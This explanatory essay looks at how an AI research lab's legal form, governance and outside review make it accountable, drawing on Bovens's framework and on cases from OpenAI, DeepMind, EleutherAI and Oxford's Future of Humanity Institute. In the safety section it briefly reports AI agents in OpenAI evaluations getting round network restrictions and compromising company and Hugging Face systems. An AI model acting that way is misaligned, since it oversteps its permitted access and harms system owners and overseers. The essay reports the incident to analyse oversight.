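# How legal form, governance and outside review make an AI research lab accountable

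## What does it mean for a research lab to be accountable?

An AI research lab is any group that does AI research under a common name. The term covers companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable AI systems, as well as independent institutes and small groups of researchers who share little more than a website. A lab is accountable when someone else can make it explain what it did and can respond if the explanation is bad. Whether anyone can do this depends on the lab's legal form, who governs it and who reviews it from outside. Most of the tools for holding a lab accountable come from company law, charity law and the long-established oversight of scientific institutes.

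It is hard to tell from outside whether a lab is accountable. Two imaginary labs in England, Alder Lab and Birch Lab, each have a website with a logo, papers, photographs of ten researchers and a list of eminent advisers. Alder is an unregistered name that its ten members agreed to use, and a grant "to Alder" goes into one member's bank account. Birch is a registered charity that employs its researchers, holds its own money and files accounts every year. Its trustees appoint the director and can dismiss her. If a funder asks what became of £200,000, Birch's trustees have to be able to answer, and they may have to repay the money themselves if it went on the wrong purpose. At Alder, the funder may have a claim against whichever member signed for the grant, but not against Alder itself.

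### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

Much of the recent writing on AI governance takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens narrowed the term because it had come to stand for almost any good behaviour by people in power. He was writing about the European Union, whose critics complained of "accountability deficits" that nobody could measure.

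The actor is the person or organisation whose conduct is at issue. The forum is the specific person or body to which the actor explains that conduct, such as a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist. An explanation addressed to the world at large has no forum. The actor's duty to explain can be legal, informal or taken on voluntarily, as when an agency commissions an audit of itself. But the actor must feel obliged to come forward, and cannot give whatever account it likes.

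Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires possible sanctions. Some would call a relationship accountable once the actor has reported and the forum has debated and judged. Bovens sides with those who say sanctions must be possible, even if the forum never uses them, because otherwise the actor is only handing over information. He counts a broad range of consequences, including fines, vetoes, forced resignations and ruined reputations. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

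*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, adds standards to Bovens's list and treats accountability as absent if any element is missing. The addition is useful for labs because, without an agreed measure of a good answer, even a reviewer who can ask anything will struggle to reach a judgement that the lab cannot dismiss.

### Why a report or an advisory board can fall short

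A lab that publishes an annual report supplies information, but nobody in particular has to read it, and the lab does not have to reply to those who do. Bovens therefore treats transparency as only a precondition of accountability.

An advisory board provides more accountability, since its named members can ask questions and form a view. OpenAI has one for the effects of its products on mental health. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI said the members would advise it and pose questions, but that it remained responsible for its own decisions. OpenAI was later planning an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, all eight members opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent and that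 minors would get in, and OpenAI carried on with the work. At one point the company's age check was mistaking about 12% of under-age users for adults.

OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely in March 2026. It is hard to tell how much the council influenced the decision, and two articles based on Financial Times reporting describe its role differently. *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (The Next Web, 2026) lists the advisers among those whose pushback ended the plan. *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* (The Decoder) links the decision to concerns among employees and investors, and mentions the council's opposition as something that came earlier. The council questioned and judged the plan, and the bad publicity after the press learned its verdict was a consequence in Bovens's loose sense. But as OpenAI described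 it, the council had no power to stop anything, so the company could have launched the feature despite a unanimous vote against it if staff and investors had been content. Much of the council's work is also advice before a decision, which Bovens classes as consultation rather than accountability, because accounting for conduct happens afterward.

Advisers can matter a great deal when a body with real powers listens to them. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements for governing AI and gave the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices the top mark for accountability. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's ratings. The agency's advisory committees ask questions and contribute to the debate, while the agency itself sees a manufacturer's evidence before a device goes on sale and can later order a recall or withdraw the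 authorisation.

### The legal vocabulary

Consequences have to land on somebody, and the law decides who that can be.

A legal person is an individual or organisation that can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. The official guide for England and Wales, *Charity types*, explains that an incorporated charity can employ staff, make contracts and own land in its own name. *Have you chosen your charity's legal form?*, from the Scottish charity regulator OSCR, advises groups that plan to do any of these things to consider incorporating.

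A brand is a name that the public recognises, but it is not a legal person. One company can trade under several brands, and researchers at three universities can publish under a single brand. Anyone with a grievance against a brand has to find the legal person behind it.

The board is the group of directors or trustees who legally govern an organisation and appoint its chief executive. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, the *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business under the board's direction unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, states in *The essential trustee* that every properly appointed member of a charity's governing body is a trustee in law, even if the charity calls them a governor or a committee member. An advisory board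 normally has no power to govern the organisation.

Fiduciary duty is a director's or trustee's legal duty of loyalty and care. Delaware directors owe it to the corporation and its stockholders, as the state explains in *The Delaware Way*. The trustees of an English charity must serve its purposes, avoid conflicts of interest and use reasonable care and skill. The Charity Commission warns that they can be liable for losses resulting from a breach, though the law generally protects trustees who acted honestly and reasonably.

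A charity is an organisation with a legally binding public purpose and no owners entitled to its profits. In the United States, it is usually a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code. A company, in the everyday sense, is a commercial business that can pay profits to its shareholders. An English charity can also take the form of a company, but that company cannot distribute a surplus to its members and can use its assets only for its charitable purposes.

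### Four things a lab can answer for

A lab can be accountable for its money, the quality of its research, how it treats people and the safety of its systems. A body that is good at judging one of these may be useless for judging another.

Money is the most familiar thing a lab has to account for. Auditors, funders and charity regulators know what to ask for and have had centuries of practice. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping, and its roots to the reign of William I, who in 1085 required England's landowners to give a count of what they owned.

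A financial audit cannot show whether a lab's experiments were sound. Judging that requires people who could have done the work themselves. Bovens calls this kind of review by peers professional accountability and names research institutes among the places where it matters most. In established professions, it comes with codes of practice and disciplinary tribunals. AI research has no licensing body, so a lab's peers can reject or criticise a paper but cannot bar its author from the profession.

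Conduct covers how a lab treats its staff, the volunteers in its studies and the people who use its products. The natural forums for conduct are employers, ethics committees and, for the most serious complaints, courts. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards written in advance.

Safety is the newest of the four and has the least settled forum. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got round network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. A financial auditor or a journal's referee would have had no reason to look at that traffic. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and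 colleagues, 2026) recounts the episode from a United Nations panel's brief and observes that at most labs an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

A lab that answers to several forums at once faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Each forum applies its own criteria, so they may reach opposite verdicts on the same act. For example, a funder may want a lab to publish everything it finds, while a security reviewer wants part of it held back. Bovens also warns of excessive accountability, where overlapping checks make an organisation cautious and rule-bound.

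### A person, a date, a number and a stop

Labs answer questions about their accountability in public all the time, often in prose that nobody could check. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a minimum. They put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses the most capable AI systems: who inside can say no, who outside checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. Each answer must contain four things:

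- a named person who owns the decision, since a committee or a job title will not do;
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will do so;
- a number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions met a challenge and how many changed because of it;
- a stop that someone has used, or has tested under independent observation, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

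An answer that lacks any of these, they argue, should go on the public record as a non-answer.

The fourth requirement is stricter about evidence than Bovens, for whom it is enough that a sanction could follow. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power that nobody has used or tested as only a claim, and Rost also looks for demonstrated enforcement. There is a good practical reason to side with them, because outsiders can't distinguish a board whose power to dismiss keeps everyone honest from one that would never dare to use it. Their cautionary case is the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

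The test should not be used to rank labs, and the paper warns that "a count of stops is not a score". Frequent stops may mean that supervisors are alert, or that the work reaching them is poor. The paper gives more weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone had to stop anything. A lab could inflate that figure too, by logging trivial objections and accepting them, so an outsider would need to see some of the decisions behind it. The paper also concedes that a record with a name on it provides only answerability, and that if the record can change nothing, "the name is decoration". Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

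### Ten people, an advisory board and no legal entity

We can now apply each part of Bovens's definition of accountability to Alder Lab. Suppose the lab studied how people confide in chatbots and published the transcripts, and a volunteer recognises her own conversation, which she never agreed to make public. She writes to the address on the lab's website and copies in the four professors on its advisory board.

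| Part of the definition | What Alder has |
|---|---|
| Actor | Ten individuals using a shared name |
| Forum | Four advisers, whom the members chose |
| Duty to explain | None towards the advisers |
| Power to question | The advisers can ask, and the members can decline to reply |
| Power to judge | The advisers can form a view and publish it |
| Possible consequences | The advisers can resign in public, but have no hold over the data, the papers or the money |

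The advisers have some power, because four public resignations would hurt a small lab, and Bovens would count that damage as a consequence. The duty to explain is weaker. If the members ignore the letter, they have broken no promise to the board, and the advisers may never learn enough to know whether they should resign.

The volunteer can also go to court, and she still has people to sue even though the lab is not a legal entity. According to the UK government's guidance, *Unincorporated associations*, such a group need not register, and its members are personally responsible for its debts and contracts. According to the South Australian government's page of the same name, someone injured by a negligent, uninsured association cannot sue the association but may be able to sue its members. That page covers only South Australia, and a privacy claim in England would depend on its own rules.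 Still, when a group is not a legal person, liability generally moves to individuals, some of whom may never have seen the transcripts.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to establish who is responsible, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A court could hold Birch, a charity, to account without first working out which researcher uploaded the file. With Alder, somebody has to trace who did what or treat all ten members as answerable, which is harsh on the member who only kept the servers running. A university that employs three of the members can discipline those three, and a journal can retract the paper, but neither has authority over Alder as a whole.

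If the lab incorporated, the volunteer would have a single defendant to sue, though the other effects would depend on which legal form the members picked. Incorporating would not strengthen the advisory board. To do that, the members would have to bind themselves, for example by agreeing in writing to answer the advisers within thirty days and to take down data when the advisers tell them to, with a funder who would withhold the next payment if they refused. They could sign such an agreement without incorporating. The agreement would create the missing duty and a consequence for breaching it, although advisers picked by the lab might be slow to invoke it.

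Alder could meet the four-part test with far less effort. It could announce that one named member has had authority since 1 March to halt any release, that the group has logged twelve decisions and changed one after a challenge, and that nobody has yet used or tested the authority to halt a release. If the log is open to inspection, this would meet every requirement of the test. The volunteer would know whom to write to, but that person still wouldn't have to reply.

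## Who is legally answerable for what a lab does?

Like Alder Lab, many famous labs are not legal persons. The name on their papers belongs to a company, a university or a charity that houses them. A lab can be an unincorporated group, a division of a company, a university centre, a project under a fiscal sponsor, or an organisation of its own. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives money for a project and takes legal responsibility for how it is spent. The table has six rows because fiscal sponsorship comes in two forms. Each row gives the usual position, but contracts can change it, especially on who owns the results.

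| Where the lab sits | Signs contracts and employs staff | Owns the results | Faces lawsuits | Can close the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unincorporated group | Individual members | Whoever made them | Individual members | The members, by agreement or by drifting away |
| Division of a company | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| University centre | The university | The university, though academics often keep copyright in their papers | The university | The university, often through a faculty |
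| Project inside a fiscal sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor | The sponsor's board |
| Separate grantee of a fiscal sponsor | The project | The project | The project, while the sponsor answers to donors for the money | The project; the sponsor can only stop paying |
| Separate organisation | The organisation | The organisation | The organisation | Its board or members, under its own rules |

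### EleutherAI before and after incorporation

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers wanted to build an open copy of OpenAI's language model GPT-3. By early 2022 they had released what was then the largest public English language model, and the lab still had no legal form. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) described a lab with no formal membership, where people belonged if they considered themselves members. The volunteers worked unpaid on donated computing, and nobody employed them to do it. Some lost interest and delivered their share late or never.

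Membership is so loose that anyone suing the members would first have to show who they were. A court would be unlikely to treat everyone who had ever posted on the server as a member.

EleutherAI incorporated as a nonprofit, the EleutherAI Institute, in early 2023. It explained that most contributors could not keep up cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour job, and that more than twenty regulars were now doing it full-time. The announcement didn't give accountability as the reason, but it did name three people who would run the institute and two members of its board.

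Incorporation gave people with a grievance a legal entity to sue. Later that year Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, and several other authors sued in New York. In their *Class Action Complaint* (2023), Huckabee, Kinnaman and colleagues accused Meta, Microsoft, two Bloomberg companies and the institute of infringing their copyright. They objected to the Pile, a collection of training text that EleutherAI had released in December 2020. About 12% of it was Books3, a set of more than 180,000 books that the plaintiffs said were pirated.

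The institute did not exist in 2020, but the complaint treated the new corporation and the old group as a single defendant. It said that an independent developer, Shawn Presser, had compiled Books3, but did not name him as a defendant. According to the law firm BakerHostetler, the authors dropped their claims against the institute "without prejudice", which left them free to sue again. The court therefore never ruled on whether the institute was liable for what volunteers did under the same name. In general, a new corporation does not inherit its founders' liabilities unless it agrees to take them on or a court decides that it is the old enterprise in a new form.

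It is still unclear who created the Books3 dataset. Publishers Weekly reports that a lawsuit filed in March 2026 attributes it to the EleutherAI collective, while the earlier complaint attributed it to Presser and some fellow enthusiasts. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands, and EleutherAI's incorporation in 2023 could not fix it for work done in 2020.

Legal responsibility may not be entirely settled for new work. EleutherAI now has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with a dozen or so regular volunteers and outside collaborators on a server that does not strongly distinguish between them. An employer is generally liable for what its employees do in the course of their work. If a volunteer or a university employee caused the harm, the claimant might have to argue about whose work it was.

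### Labs inside companies

A division is part of a company, while a subsidiary is a separate legal person whose shares a parent company holds. It's often hard to tell from outside which of the two a lab is. The public knows Google DeepMind as a single lab, for example, but there is also a British company called DeepMind Technologies Limited, which has its own directors and files its own accounts.

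According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, the company earned £1.3 billion that year, all of it from research for other companies in the group owned by Alphabet, Google's parent. Those companies employ its whole workforce. Its two directors are Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, is not a director. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, which was probably the biggest change in the lab's history, but according to the accounts it had "no impact on the operations of the company". Anyone who looks DeepMind up in the companies register will find a legal person with an auditor but learn little about who directs the research.

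DeepMind's leaders had hoped for much more independence. According to a report in the magazine *1843*, relayed by 9to5Google, DeepMind and Google signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before Google bought the lab in 2014. The agreement reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The report relied on an unnamed source for the contract.

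DeepMind's managers later negotiated with Google for a new legal structure. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarised a Wall Street Journal story about how the talks ended. The managers' proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofits use. They reportedly thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were working on. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead.

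A subsidiary cannot leave its parent without the parent's consent, so the managers had nobody to appeal to. The 2014 agreement would also have been awkward to enforce. Unless it also gave someone outside the group the right to enforce it, DeepMind's directors would have had to sue the shareholder that could replace them.

A lab that starts as a separate company can also become part of another. In February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, announced the deal himself (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla, which Musk also runs, had disclosed a $2 billion investment in xAI the month before, so Tesla's shareholders now had a stake in a subsidiary of SpaceX. People can still bring claims against xAI itself, but SpaceX now has the power to close the lab or replace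 its directors.

### University centres

A university centre usually has no legal existence apart from the university. Its director may raise millions and still be unable to hire anyone, because the university is the legal party to the grant and employs the staff.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, and it became an early centre of research on AI risk. At its peak it had about 40 staff, and its largest grant, £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, came in 2018. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's researchers, recounts that much of this money went unspent. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and in 2020 it froze hiring and fundraising. In late 2023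 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Friction between the institute and the university had been building for years. Staff jokingly used "the Oxford" as a unit of work equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into a usable account after the funder and the university had both approved it. The institute had chosen to hire people on two- or three-year contracts because the university made it nearly impossible to dismiss anyone. The faculty could later wind the institute down easily by letting those contracts run out.

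Sandberg admits that the institute was partly to blame because it put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would come across. His account gives only one side, and Oxford's statement called the closure a difficult decision and thanked the researchers but gave no reasons. The institute answered to a body that could close it, but outsiders can't tell whether the faculty objected to its research, its conduct or the amount of paperwork it created.

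The institute's AI governance team had already left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. When people leave a university like this, grants, equipment and data normally stay unless the university agrees to transfer them.

### Fiscal sponsorship

A small lab that wants to accept donations without setting up a charity can ask an existing charity to act as its fiscal sponsor. The two common forms of sponsorship assign legal responsibility differently.

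Under comprehensive sponsorship, which American lawyers call Model A, the project is legally part of the sponsor. The sponsor employs the project's director, holds its money and owns what it produces, much as a university does with a research centre. Under a pre-approved grant relationship, or Model C, the project remains a separate group or company that hires its own staff and is responsible for its own conduct. The sponsor collects donations and passes them on as grants under a written agreement. In the United States, the sponsor has to keep real control over how the project uses the money, because tax law does not let a charity merely pass on tax-deductible gifts to a group that isn't a charity.

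Both kinds of project may have a polished website and a "donate" button that leads to the sponsor. The quickest way to tell them apart is to ask who employs the director.

Effective Ventures Foundation UK, an English charity, used the comprehensive model. It housed several well-known projects of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. These included 80,000 Hours, a careers service, and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income. Each had its own name, staff and following, but neither was a separate charity.

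On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt amid suspicions of crime. The charity Effective Ventures held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates. One of the charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to an FTX grant fund. The charity reported the matter to its regulator eight days after the bankruptcy, and the regulator opened a formal inquiry in December.

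The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) largely cleared the trustees. They had excluded their two conflicted colleagues from decisions about FTX, set the FTX money aside, consulted the National Crime Agency and taken independent legal advice. The charity eventually repaid about $4.25 million. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money but did find weak controls. The charity had not trained trustees or staff to recognise conflicts of interest, and it did not require new trustees to disclose them until October 2022. It had not followed its financial policies consistently and had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Both trustees with FTX connections resigned during the inquiry.

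This was accountability in Bovens's full sense. The Commission could demand documents from the trustees and from third parties, and it published its judgement. But the process took seventeen months, and the charity warned supporters in a notice, *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, that legal complications would limit what it could tell them in the meantime. The findings also concerned the charity as a whole, so a donor to 80,000 Hours could learn that its sponsor had lacked proper financial controls, but not whether 80,000 Hours had spent its money well.

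### What a name proves

A business in the UK needs official approval to call itself an "institute", which sounds more substantial than "lab". Companies House, the UK's company registrar, includes "institute" among the sensitive words in its guide *Incorporation and names*. The rule applies to trading names as well as registered ones, and using such a word without approval is an offence that can lead to a fine.

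Approval normally goes only to an established organisation that already works as an institute under another name. Companies House expects it to do research at the highest level or to be a professional body of the highest standing. Officials consider factors such as whether there is a good reason for the body to exist, what support it has from existing organisations and whether it provides training. Applicants must submit the views of at least one relevant body. A new group may do better to register under a different name and apply again later. If a company won approval with misleading information, the authorities can order it to change its name within five years of registration.

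Alder's members did not need permission to use "lab" because the word is not on the list. The Office for Students' *University title* explains that "university centre" is restricted.

In the UK, a company with "institute" in its name has probably satisfied an official at some point that it was a serious organisation, but that isn't evidence that its current research is good. An institute also isn't necessarily a separate legal person. The Future of Humanity Institute, for example, was part of a university for nineteen years. The EleutherAI Institute incorporated in Delaware, where the British registrar has no authority.

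The small print on a lab's website is more useful, because a UK company must display its registered name on its site. Most private companies' names end in "Limited" or "Ltd", which other businesses may not use misleadingly. Some nonprofit companies have permission to omit this ending, so a name without it may still belong to a limited company. Anyone who deals with a company in the course of business can ask in writing for its registered office address, and the company must reply within five working days.

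### A misspent grant and a leaked dataset

Suppose an English lab receives £100,000 to study conversations between people and chatbots. The lead researcher spends £30,000 of it on computing for an unrelated project. A colleague then leaves the conversations on an open server with the participants' names attached. The funder wants its £30,000 back, and the participants want compensation.

Responsibility for the grant depends mainly on who signed the agreement with the funder, and responsibility for the leak on who was the "controller", the term in UK data protection law for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The controller must normally report a breach like this to the data protection regulator within 72 hours, and participants can claim compensation from the controller. The lead researcher may also be personally liable wherever the lab is housed, particularly if she lied to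 the funder.

If the lab is an unincorporated group, the member who signed the grant agreement may have to repay the £30,000 personally and then try to recover it from the others. The members who planned the dataset together are probably joint controllers. If so, a participant could claim the full amount from any one of them, and would have reason to choose a member with assets such as a house.

If the lab is a division of a company, the company owes the refund and is the controller. If the lab is in a subsidiary, claims go to the subsidiary first. A parent company is not liable just because it owns the shares, although English courts have allowed claims against parents that took part in the activity that caused the harm. In a group arranged like Alphabet, one company may hold the research contract and another may employ the researchers, so participants might need a lawyer to identify the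 right defendant.

If the lab is a university centre, the university repays the funder, reports the leak and deals with the participants. It can discipline both researchers. It can also freeze the whole centre's spending while it investigates, which would punish colleagues who had done nothing wrong. The funder would have little say in this unless the grant agreement provided for it.

**Fiscally sponsored project.** If the project is part of the sponsor, the sponsor is responsible for both the money and the leak, and its trustees may have to explain themselves to the Charity Commission. If the project is a separate grantee, the funder claims the £30,000 from the sponsor, which then has to recover it from the project. The participants have to pursue the project, because it decided how to use their data. If the project never incorporated, they have to sue individuals, even though a reputable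 charity handled the donations.

A lab that is a separate organisation is itself legally answerable for what it does, so participants have one obvious party to sue. But the members of a limited company are not normally liable for its debts. If a new lab with £5,000 in the bank and no insurance lost in court, it could be unable to pay, and the participants may get nothing. A funder can reduce this risk by requiring insurance before it releases the grant.

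## Which legal forms bind a lab to a purpose, and who can enforce them?

A participant whose data leaks can sue a lab for harming her, but it is much harder to find someone who can sue it for abandoning its purpose. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose mission statements all promise to benefit humanity but whose legal forms differ. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary company. OpenAI began as a charity and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of those affected. Anthropic is also a PBC, with a trust attached. Lévesque argues that all three end up following the market when money and mission conflict.

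Only someone with standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim, can object in court. The table compares who has standing to enforce a lab's purpose under four legal forms.

| | Ordinary Delaware company | US 501(c)(3) charity | English charity | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to a purpose | None beyond lawful business for the company and its stockholders | Must pursue its charitable purpose | Must pursue only charitable purposes, for the public benefit | Must balance profit, a stated public benefit and the people affected |
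| Profits | Can go to stockholders | Must stay with the purpose | Must stay with the purpose | Can go to stockholders |
| Regular filings | Short annual report to the state; far more if listed | Form 990 every year, open to the public | Accounts and a trustees' report every year | The same as an ordinary company, plus a benefit statement to stockholders every two years |
| Who can sue over the purpose | Stockholders, but only to protect the company and their own interests | The attorney general, directors and occasionally a donor | The Attorney General, the Charity Commission, trustees, and interested people who get permission | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or less if the company is listed |
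| Main remedies | Damages and court orders | Recovery of assets, removal of directors, court orders; separately, tax penalties | Repayment, removal of trustees, an interim manager | Mostly court orders |

### Ordinary companies

An ordinary company can announce any mission, but a stockholder who dislikes the mission has more legal power than a member of the public who relies on it. For example, the two men who controlled Craigslist, the classified advertising site, wanted to preserve its public-service culture, so they adopted a plan to stop eBay, which held more than a quarter of the shares, from buying more. eBay sued, and in 2010 a Delaware court cancelled the plan. The judge held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not defend a policy of openly declining to maximise the company's value for stockholders.

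Directors have more freedom than the case might suggest, because courts seldom overrule a board that expects caution to be profitable eventually. The board of an ordinary AI company could delay a model for safety and would very likely win if a stockholder sued. But if it decided to release the model, nobody could use the mission statement to stop it.

Most AI founders seem comfortable with this. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris found that only 4 of 96 American startups had a public-interest structure.

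### American charities

A lab that wants to be a 501(c)(3) charity usually has to show that its work is educational or scientific. Scientific research qualifies only if it serves the public interest. Under Treasury regulations, a lab can meet that test by offering its patents, copyrights and processes to the public on equal terms, by doing research for the government, or by directing its research towards a public benefit, for example by publishing scientific information that anyone interested can read.

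A lab can qualify by the last route if it publishes its findings, even if a sponsor keeps the patents, so the tax rule does not force a charity to release its code or models. But the regulations exclude ordinary commercial testing, so an institute that only ran routine checks on one company's chatbots for a fee would have trouble qualifying, even if the checks were useful.

The tax code also bars a charity from passing its earnings to founders, directors or other insiders, except as reasonable pay for work or a fair price for something they sell it. An insider who takes more owes a tax of 25% of the excess, which rises to 200% if he doesn't return the excess in time. Reasonable pay can be very large, particularly in AI, where a charity competes with companies for staff. A charity can also own shares in a for-profit company whose outside investors can profit, as OpenAI's nonprofit does.

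Most charities must send the Internal Revenue Service a Form 990 each year, and anyone can read it. The form lists the charity's mission, income, spending and directors, and the pay of its senior staff. It usually leaves out donors' names. A charity that normally takes in $50,000 or less can file a brief electronic notice instead, so the public can learn very little about the smallest labs from these filings.

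The nonprofit's mission statement in OpenAI's form for 2024 no longer mentioned safety or being "unconstrained" by a need to make money for investors, according to Bizz Buzz's *From nonprofit idealism to corporate power*. The article took this as a sign that profit now came before safety. The wording is weak evidence of that, since OpenAI's website still discussed safety as part of its mission. But the form did let outsiders compare the nonprofit's official purpose from one year to the next, although OpenAI didn't file it until late 2025.

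Only a court can order a charitable lab to return to its original purpose, usually at the request of the state attorney general, who enforces a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. The IRS can withdraw the lab's tax exemption but cannot give that order. An attorney general can demand documents and ask a judge to recover assets, remove directors or block a transaction. The people a charity is meant to help usually have no standing to sue, which excludes nearly everyone when the purpose is to benefit humanity.

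Relying on the attorney general alone to enforce a lab's purpose is risky. In ProMarket's *Does Elon Musk's Lawsuit Against OpenAI Have Merit?* (2024), one contributor called attorneys general "notoriously underresourced" and doubted that even a worried one would accept the cost and political trouble of suing OpenAI's leaders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware later intervened, but they negotiated conditions for OpenAI's restructuring instead of going to court. OpenAI's case was also unusually prominent, and a lab with a budget of $400,000 could drift from its purpose for years before any state office looked into it.

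### English charities and the German gGmbH

In England, a specialist regulator, the Charity Commission, is responsible for enforcing charities' purposes. It opened its inquiry into Effective Ventures without a lawsuit. It can also take stronger steps than that case needed, such as freezing a charity's bank account, suspending or removing trustees, and appointing an interim manager to take over. A charitable company also needs the Commission's consent to change its purposes.

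Charitable research must be on a worthwhile subject, and the charity must share the useful results with the public. Suppose Birch Lab's trustees turned it into a private consultancy for one chatbot company. A researcher at Birch could complain to the Commission for free, even if she had no right to sue. The Commission could then investigate, though it might decide that other cases were more urgent.

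Someone with an interest in the charity can bring a private claim if the Commission or a judge gives permission. The interest has to be clearly greater than an ordinary member of the public's, which would exclude most people who only read Birch's papers. Requiring permission protects small charities from spending money on hopeless lawsuits, but it also gives officials a say in whether a critic can go to court.

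In Germany, a lab can become a *gemeinnützige GmbH*, or gGmbH, a limited company that commits itself to public-benefit work in return for tax relief. Science and research qualify. The shareholders can appoint the managers but cannot take the profits, and if the company closes they can recover no more than they put in. The local tax office checks that the company does what its articles require. If the company breaks the rules on its assets, the office can demand up to ten years of unpaid tax. That is a serious threat to a lab with money, but the office cannot appoint new managers to run an abandoned research programme.

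### How a PBC balances profit and purpose

A PBC must state at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. According to Lévesque, Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance the stated benefit, the stockholders' financial interests, and the best interests of people the company materially affects. The code does not specify how much weight each should get.

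Suppose a PBC's safety team wants two more months to test a model, and a competitor is about to release a better one. The directors, none of whom has a personal conflict of interest, read and discuss the team's objections, then release the model anyway. Delaware law treats them as having done their duty unless the decision was one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Their decision would probably meet that standard, but so would a decision to give the safety team its two months, even if the delay lost the company a billion dollars in sales.

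The form therefore protects directors who want to put the mission first but does little to compel those who don't. Under this law, the owners of Craigslist would have had a much stronger defense against eBay. That protection is worth having, but *Developments in the Law*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, questions whether AI companies have prepared for the right threat, suggesting that the greatest threat to a private AI company's mission may come from other groups around it in the technology industry rather than from its traditional shareholders. A law that shields directors from stockholders' lawsuits would do little about pressure from those groups.

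At least once every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those affected by its conduct. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board chooses the objectives and standards and also makes the assessment.

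Delaware does not require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, though a company can bind itself to do either in its certificate or bylaws. Without such a promise, a journalist cannot tell whether a private PBC has reported at all. OpenAI must report publicly every year because the attorneys general made that one of their conditions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the company's restructuring.

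### Who can sue a PBC

The people the public benefit is meant to help cannot enforce it. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in that benefit. They can still sue if the company injures them or breaks a contract with them, but they can't sue on the ground that the board gave the mission too little weight.

Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the purpose of a public benefit corporation (PBC). In a private PBC, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. In a PBC listed on a national stock exchange, they must own at least 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

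For a company valued at $965 billion, the thresholds are:

- while it is private, 2% × $965 billion = $19.3 billion of stock, if every share is worth the same;
- once it is listed, $2 million of stock, or about 0.0002% of the company.

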